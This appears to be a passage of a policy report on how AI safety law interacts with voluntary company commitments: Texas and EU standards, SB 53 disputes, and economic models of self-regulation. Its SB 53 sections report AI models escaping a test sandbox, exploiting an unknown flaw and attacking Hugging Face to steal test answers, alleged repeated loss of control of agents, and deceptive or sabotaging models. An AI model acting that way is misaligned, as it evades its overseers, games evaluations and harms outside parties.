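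### The NIST defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) includes a NIST defence. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act in June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A court cannot find a company liable if the company discovered the violation through feedback, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to "substantially" comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

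Texas requires less than Colorado did in 2024. The word "substantially" leaves room for gaps, and the act doesn't specify who has to prove compliance. Read literally, the defence requires the company to discover the violation but not to fix it, although a judge might read in a duty to do so. Separately, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company cures the violation and explains in writing how it did so and what it changed to prevent another. Companies that do neither face penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

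A company that wins with the NIST defence is also protected from penalties by state licensing agencies. These agencies may suspend a business's licence or fine it up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

The practical damage is probably small because the duties are narrow. The act forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. A company whose internal review finds an accidental bias has probably not broken that rule. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can still demand information about a system, including how the company tests it and its known limitations.

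### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption in Europe

The European legal link is stronger than either American one, but it does not involve ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Act's *Article 40*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and general-purpose models that meet harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

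ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard written for general use, and the Commission has not listed it as a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", but adds that European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, so ISO/IEC 42001 could gain this status one day. Until then, a certificate may help a company organise its paperwork, but an inspector does not have to treat it as proof.

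The European bodies wrote their own management standard instead. In July 2026 they published EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records the standard's publication in the Official Journal on 14 October.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not gain legal force through EN 18286 either. If a harmonised standard makes another document indispensable, anyone relying on the standard for the presumption of conformity must follow that document too. Adam Leon Smith reports in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the drafters of EN 18286 deliberately avoided such references and put tables comparing it with other standards in optional annexes.

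Like the ISO standard, EN 18286 concerns how a company is run. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements for the system itself. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission identifies these as Articles 9 to 15, which include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, so a provider should check the Commission's listing decision to see exactly what EN 18286 covers. The provider of a hiring tool must in any case show separately that the tool is accurate enough and that people can oversee it.

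For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, the provider assesses its own system's conformity. Outside assessors are involved mainly for biometric systems and regulated products. The presumption of conformity therefore often depends on the provider's own judgement, though authorities can still request documents, carry out inspections, and show that the system does not comply. Following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models creates no such presumption.

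### How late standards helped to postpone the high-risk duties

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and EN 18286 reached the Official Journal ten weeks after that date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect on 27 July. It delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year.

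The official reason for the delay is that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly and put the duties' effective start at risk, and the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks.

The delay will still have lasting effects. A system whose type and model was lawfully on the market before the duties start can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch hiring or credit-scoring systems that qualify for this exemption.

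In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions condemned the wider package of changes as a historic retreat on digital rights. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor worried about the effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

The standards were late, as the Commission said, but providers could still meet their duties. Harmonised standards are optional, and a provider may prove compliance in other ways, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The Act also let the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies missed their deadline. Following these would have given providers the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission did not have them ready either.

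Company pressure may also have caused the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the postponement. Late standards gave the Commission a defensible reason for the delay, and nobody can tell whether legislators would have accepted it without that reason.

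The Commission's first proposal would have tied the start of the duties to when standards and other support became available. Companies help write those standards, so the businesses facing the duties would have had some influence over when they began. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the deadline won't move automatically if the standards bodies are late again, but lawmakers could still postpone it a second time.

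### What a discount on the fine does to a company's choice

An invented example shows how a legal link can change a company's behaviour. Suppose breaking a duty carries a $10 million fine and the regulator detects one breach in five. The expected fine is one-fifth of $10 million, or $2 million. Compliance costs $1.5 million, so a company that cares only about money complies.

Suppose the legislature cuts the fine by 90% for any company with a certificate, which costs $0.3 million and can be earned without complying. The fine then falls to $1 million and the expected fine to $0.2 million.

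| What the company does | Spending | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million |
| Breaks the duty without a certificate | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Breaks the duty with a certificate | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Breaks the duty under a review that doubles detection | The reviewer's fee | $4 million | $4 million plus the fee |

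The company buys the certificate instead of complying and saves $1 million. The legislature has left the duty in force but removed this company's reason to obey it. A smaller discount could have the same effect. With these numbers, any cut of more than 40% makes the certificate cheaper than compliance.

A review that passes its findings to the regulator has the opposite effect. If it doubles the chance of detection to 40%, the expected fine rises to $4 million and complying becomes much cheaper than violating. But if the 90% discount also applies, the expected fine falls to $0.4 million. Adding the cost of the certificate brings the total to $0.7 million, less than half the cost of complying. With reporting in place, complying is cheaper only if the discount is below 70%.

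A company that intends to break the duty won't volunteer for a reviewer who reports to the regulator. Only companies that already comply would accept, perhaps to impress customers, and the regulator would learn little from them. To attract others, the legislature has to offer a reward that a company can't collect while it stays in breach. Colorado's 2024 defence did this by requiring the company to cure the violation. The 60-day cure period in the 2026 act is a weaker deterrent, because a company could put off spending the $1.5 million until the attorney general wrote to it. In the example, that happens one time in five, so the expected cost is $0.3 million. The exception for knowing violations should stop a company from planning this, if the attorney general can prove what it knew.

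The example leaves out a lot, including any benefit from the certificate itself. Potoski and Prakash estimated that ISO 14001 reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance, so a certified company might meet part of the duty even if it joined for the discount. The certifier might also refuse to certify a company in open breach, even though the company pays its bill.

Breaking the law can cost a company more than the fine. Victims may sue, customers may leave, and a regulator may order a product off the market, which could cost far more than $10 million. If those losses added $1.5 million to the expected cost of a breach, the company with the certificate would face a total of $2 million and would comply after all. Managers may also obey a law because they think they should, and few know the real chance of being caught.

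The example also assumes that the regulator's behaviour stays fixed. A small office could instead use certificates to send its inspectors to uncertified companies, and so catch more of their breaches. It could also trust the certificates too much, as inspectors may have done with ISO 14001. Because the example puts no figure on the harm from a breach, it shows what the company will do but not how much the public loses.

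The size of actual fines also matters. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so at a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $200,000. A company that would have to spend $1.5 million to avoid one violation would have no financial reason to comply, even without a certificate, and a 90% discount on the fine would save it at most $180,000. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is €300 million. At the same chance of detection, the expected fine would be €60 million and the same discount would be worth €54 million.

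## Compare company safety promises before and after a law attached to them

Large AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and legally required them to follow those frameworks. Comparing the companies' conduct before and after that date is a rough test of what a binding duty adds to a promise. It is rough because it covers few companies and less than a year under the law. The models also became far more capable over the same period, which probably made the promises harder to keep.

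### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to check whether they did.

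Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and gathered what each of the 16 companies had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

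The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
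| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and most of those earned the watermarking points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. The paper's score for the security of model weights is 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

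A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. The low security score may therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Wang and colleagues were lenient in other ways, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether any company changed its conduct because of a promise.

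These scores are now dated, and newer assessments look at different promises. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, graded companies on the commitments they made in Seoul, and only Anthropic did relatively well, with a B–. Both groups want stricter oversight of AI companies, so their grades are less reliable than their descriptions of what each company published.

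In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing tools in American courts to the EU's AI Act, and rated the frontier companies' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. Rost was the only rater and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other analysts to test.

### What the Seoul promise produced

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise than the one the White House had obtained. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set risk thresholds and named the protective measures it would take if a threshold were crossed.

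Most large developers met the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that published frameworks around the Paris summit, while Google DeepMind updated its own. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. A voluntary promise with a deadline and a visible product can evidently get companies to write documents, but the report finds that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain because outsiders have done little to assess compliance.

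Whether companies obeyed the documents is a separate question. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking, reports that xAI's February 2025 version consisted largely of placeholders. In August the company published a fuller version with an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

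Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, and the mode then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may well have done the further tests, but nobody outside the company could confirm it at the time.

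In both cases, the companies' own explanations are about which models a rule covers. A company loses little by leaving this vague in a document it interprets itself.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained one of the firmest promises any developer had made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model reached that level.

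Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on risk reports, outside review of those reports, a safety roadmap and industry-wide recommendations, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. It publishes older versions alongside the current one, many with the changes marked, so anyone can see how the promises changed.

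Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave his reasons in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" inside the company. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

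If competition was the problem, a law that binds every developer would solve it, because no company would fall behind its competitors by pausing. Such a law would not remove Karnofsky's reason. A company that must stop when its own tests show a dangerous capability has a motive not to find one, and a legal penalty would strengthen that motive unless somebody else ran the tests.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

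### A delay that no law required

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

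The delay is the best recent evidence that a developer will make a real sacrifice without a legal duty to do so. Its effect on public safety is probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The company also chose the delay's length and timing and can end it at any time, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to a danger that the company had described in advance.

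### What the laws require of a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it leaves the framework's content mostly to the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill set no particular standards for these plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, calls this a very low floor because a company chooses its own plan, may change it as needed and must only avoid breaking it or lying about it. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets the public see when a company weakens its promises but does not stop the company from doing so.

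The law requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted those summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials can therefore compare a company's summaries with its public framework, but watchdog groups have only the published documents.

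New York's RAISE Act will put the same central duty on the same developers from 2027, with the stricter reporting and disclosure rules described earlier. But CSIS notes that New York's legislators removed protections for whistleblowers, employees who report dangerous practices, while California kept them. Whistleblowers matter especially under laws of this kind because the evidence that a company ignored its own framework is usually inside the company.

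The EU AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models are broad, with little detail on how to meet them. The voluntary Code of Practice provides that detail for companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in some other way.

Signatories can't write all of their own rules. The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe, or the provider can't find suitable evaluators. It covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation, that the American state laws leave out. It also sets incident-report deadlines by severity, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies can argue over the exceptions, but European officials can cite a common text, whereas Californian officials can cite only the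 company's own.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk thresholds. A High rating triggers protections against misaligned models, meaning ones that deceive their developers, hide their abilities or sabotage safety work.

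The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing the model without those protections. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". The company said the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests.

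Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gave critics another argument by advertising the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" that involve research and tool use. Long tasks under a user's direction are close enough to independent operation over days that a regulator would want to see the test results, though the two are not the same.

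The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed. Before 2026, the dispute would have been about a company's good faith, but SB 53 made it a possible violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. The company wrote the ambiguous sentence and then interpreted it in the safety report for the model it was releasing. A court might not accept that interpretation, but none has ruled on what the framework required.

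### A separate document for the law

Two of the leading developers now keep one document for the law and another for their voluntary policy.

| Company | Voluntary policy | Document for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, with the more detailed commitments | Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines risk tiers but attaches no binding protections to them, by Gallagher's account |
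| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds that trigger protections | Frontier Governance Framework, with three risk tiers in four categories |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, just before it took effect, published the document that the law enforces. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy and argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Since the detailed commitments are in the voluntary policy, in February Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the legal document.

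*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, which commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so the legal document is broader on that point. EU rules may explain why, since they cover large-scale manipulation, which the American state laws omit.

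OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6, in its June preview or July release, or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI did assess Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level.

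This looks like a clearer breach than the Codex dispute because anyone can check whether a company published a tier. But it may not be a breach, because a promise to assign a tier doesn't always include publishing it, and OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. Still, if a company can satisfy its legal framework with assessments that nobody outside the company sees, the framework does little to help the public judge the model.

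The split also makes SB 53 harder to use. In February, critics accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring the Preparedness Framework. By July, Nolan (2026) was describing the same framework as a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*. Anyone accusing a company of breaking the law must now first establish which of the company's documents it covers.

### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of SB 53

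In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

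OpenAI had promised in the Preparedness Framework to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate protections. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached that level. Johnston thought so too, but noted that the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

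SB 53 did not require the company to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Their voluntary disclosure of a serious event that the binding reporting duty did not cover is the strongest recent example of voluntary review providing information beyond what the law requires.

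The event also changed what OpenAI wanted from legislators. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request after an embarrassing failure, having made none during three years of voluntary promises.

### How the law on deception reaches voluntary promises

A company can face legal action over a voluntary promise even if no AI law requires it to keep it. American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and a company may be deceiving customers if it says it tests its models under strict control but doesn't.

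California has used this approach against OpenAI. After opening a formal investigation and issuing a subpoena, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs for weeks that its AI agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

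The claim that OpenAI misled people relies on the company's voluntary statements, because the state needs a public assurance to compare with its conduct. The public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so the state could bring it against a company that had promised nothing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI was willing to disclose the July attack but not the full list of incidents.

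The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has similar power nationwide. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and then fine the company for breaking it.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said that people at other AI companies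 had received similar demands.

The request for marketing materials fits a deception inquiry, but the commission can also examine practices that are unfair without being deceptive, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law. Anthropic told investors in a filing that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and predicted that it would receive disproportionate government scrutiny. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that regulators stepped up these investigations just as companies began adopting the White House's September commitment, so the commitment did not persuade regulators to hold back.

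### Were the voluntary frameworks drafts of the laws?

Supporters of voluntary review argue that companies develop safety practices that legislators later write into law. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before federal rules built on them. He adds that a record of voluntary use helps legislators see which rules are workable. GovAI states that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

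California's legislature acknowledged that SB 53 made an existing industry practice compulsory. Researchers at Oxford found that several company frameworks largely aligned with the EU's Code.

CSIS says that laws and company policies "evolved together". The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, not from a company. Many of the same people worked on several texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's vetoed bill and then led the Code's work on technical risks. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote both the frontier AI report commissioned by California's governor and the study that scored the White House commitments. Similar ideas could have reached the laws through these people even if no company had published a framework.

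Legislators also copied the format of the frameworks more readily than their strongest commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to stop under stated conditions. Neither California nor New York requires developers to make such a promise, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own by the time New York signed its final text. Voluntary practice helped determine what kind of document the laws require, but there is much weaker evidence that it made them stricter. The vetoed California bill went further than voluntary practice, since it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

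### Does punishing broken promises teach companies to promise less?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its safety framework but not for writing a weak one. The legally safest response is to promise little, and a company's lawyers will probably recommend that. Rules against deception create the same incentive, since a company that never claimed constant oversight of its tests can't mislead anyone about it.

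Anthropic's thin legal document is the best evidence that this happens. The timing fits, and no other change explains why a company with a detailed policy would write a vaguer one for the regulator. OpenAI's document is evidence against it, because it added a risk category that the voluntary framework lacked. Two companies are too few to settle this, and Gallagher's reading of Anthropic's document comes from a group that campaigns against weak commitments.

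The end of Anthropic's promise to pause is much weaker evidence, even though it came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Karnofsky and Kaplan blamed competition and the pressure on internal judgements. Anthropic had also already put its legal duties in a separate document, so it had little reason to weaken the voluntary one because of SB 53. Companies also retreated from promises before any such law existed. In early 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complicated world situation.

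SB 53's fine is also too small to be a likely reason, on its own, for a company to rewrite its policies. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every half hour. Lawsuits, regulators' demands for documents and investors' reactions to a confirmed violation could cost far more. If promises do shrink, the suits and investigations of autumn 2026 are a more plausible cause than the fines, and the effect should show in the frameworks and safety reports that companies publish in 2027.

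A legal minimum would weaken the incentive to promise little, because a company could no longer comply by writing less. The commentator Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of prescribed standards, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. Gallagher largely accepts that legislators should not write technical rules, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them. The EU's Code is a compromise between the two positions, since independent experts led the drafting and companies took part. Signing is voluntary, so a company that finds the Code too demanding can decline and argue that it complies in another way.

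Short and Toffel found that companies kept their self-policing commitments better under heavy surveillance, so closer monitoring of the promises they have already made may also help. Anyone judging a new voluntary layer can begin by comparing a company's voluntary policy with the framework it wrote for the law. If a commitment appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can withdraw it without breaching the framework, so it should not count as a safeguard.

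## Ask whether the review reduces pressure for new law: models and survey experiments

A voluntary promise can affect the law even if no court enforces it. Legislators tend to pass safety laws when people press for them, and a company that polices itself may persuade those people that they no longer need to. Researchers have had to study this effect indirectly. Economists have modelled how rational companies, campaigners and regulators would behave, and other researchers have told people about voluntary programmes and asked whether they still want a law.

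### How an industry can head off a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare political campaigning with entry into a market. An established company can keep a rival out by making entry unprofitable. An industry can similarly deter consumers from campaigning for a law by voluntarily cutting its pollution. Organising and lobbying cost consumers time and money, so they campaign only if the law is worth more to them than the campaign costs. Voluntary cuts reduce what a law would add, and if they are large enough, campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

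Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI safety law would give the public 80 units of safety, and that campaigning for it and getting it passed would cost the public 25. The public campaigns because its net gain would be 55. But if the industry voluntarily provides 55 units before the campaign starts, the law would add only 25 more. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to campaign. If the industry keeps its promise, the public is no worse off than it would have been with the law.

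If the industry delivers only half of what it promised and the public can't see this, the public still believes it has 55 units when it has 27.5, and it doesn't campaign. If the public can see the shortfall, it knows that the law would add 52.5 units for a campaign cost of 25, so it campaigns.

| What happens | Safety | Cost of campaign | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public campaigns and the law passes | 80 | 25 | 55 |
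| The industry promises 55 and delivers it | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| The industry delivers half and nobody can see it | 27.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| The industry delivers half, the public sees it and gets the law | 80 | 25 | 55 |

How much the public gains from an industry's promise depends on whether outsiders can see if the industry keeps it. If the industry knows the public is watching, it has a reason to deliver in full, because a shortfall would bring on the law it wanted to avoid. If nobody can check, it can do half the work and still avoid the law.

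The public must also still be able to act on a shortfall it sees. Campaigners who accept a promise may disband, and legislators may move on to other subjects. If restarting the campaign cost 60 instead of 25, the public would accept even a shortfall it could see, because the law would add only 52.5. The last row of the table also ignores the period of too little safety before the law passes.

A public that only suspects cheating should ask for more. If people think there is an even chance that the industry will deliver only half of what it promises, an offer of 55 is worth about 41 to them on average, and they will campaign. The industry would have to offer about 73 to stop them. A reviewer whom the public trusts could confirm delivery and bring the offer needed back down to 55, so an industry that means to keep its promise has good reason to pay for an honest review. An industry that plans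 to deliver only half would gain even more from a reviewer whom the public wrongly trusts, because it could offer 55, deliver 27.5 and face no campaign.

The example treats the public as one person, but a few campaigners usually bear most of the cost of a campaign, while everybody gets the safety. When the industry provides 55 units of safety instead of 80, the campaigners save the 25 they would have spent, but people who would never have campaigned lose 25 units and save nothing. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. Anyone who uses that result to defend a voluntary scheme should specify whose gains and losses they are counting.

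Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of the theory on American data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law. However, places with many conservationists probably also have customers and neighbours who complain to companies directly, so fear of a law may not be the whole explanation. The finding also does not show that the firms' restraint stopped a law from being passed.

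Like the studies of Responsible Care, this test needed emissions data, and AI has no equivalent. For now, most promises about AI safety are closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth, because few people outside a company would know if it delivered only half of what it promised.

### Delay when a regulator is waiting

The public in the example decides once whether to campaign, but real disputes over regulation last for years. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models an ongoing dispute between a firm, activists and a regulator. At any moment the firm can regulate itself, the regulator can impose a rule, and the activists can start or stop a boycott. Either kind of regulation is permanent and ends the game. Public regulation costs more than self-regulation because the regulator has to monitor the firm and the firm has to deal with the paperwork.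 Both would therefore prefer self-regulation to a public rule, but the firm would most like to do nothing.

Leaving the activists aside, if the regulator were certain to act soon, the firm would regulate itself first to avoid the paperwork. But if the regulator could count on that, it would wait, and a firm that expects the regulator to wait does nothing. No fixed plan is stable, so in the only equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side wants to change), each side acts at random, with a constant chance of acting in any given period.

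Each side acts at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting. The firm therefore regulates itself at the rate *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*, where *r* is the rate at which both sides discount the future, *s* is the yearly value of self-regulation to the regulator, and *q* is the extra yearly cost to the regulator of running a public rule. The regulator acts at the rate *rc*/*k*, where *c* is the firm's yearly cost of self-regulation and *k* is the extra yearly cost that a public rule would impose on it. The average wait until one of them acts is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates.

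The results below use invented numbers. The discount rate is 5%, self-regulation is worth 10 a year to the regulator, and the firm pays 3 a year for self-regulation or 4 for a public rule.

| | Public rule costs the regulator an extra 2 a year | Public rule costs the regulator an extra 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's rate of self-regulating, per year | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Regulator's rate of acting, per year | 0.15 | 0.15 |
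| Average wait before either happens | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| Chance that it ends in a public rule | 43% | 67% |
| Value to activists, compared with a rule on the first day | 87.5% | 82% |

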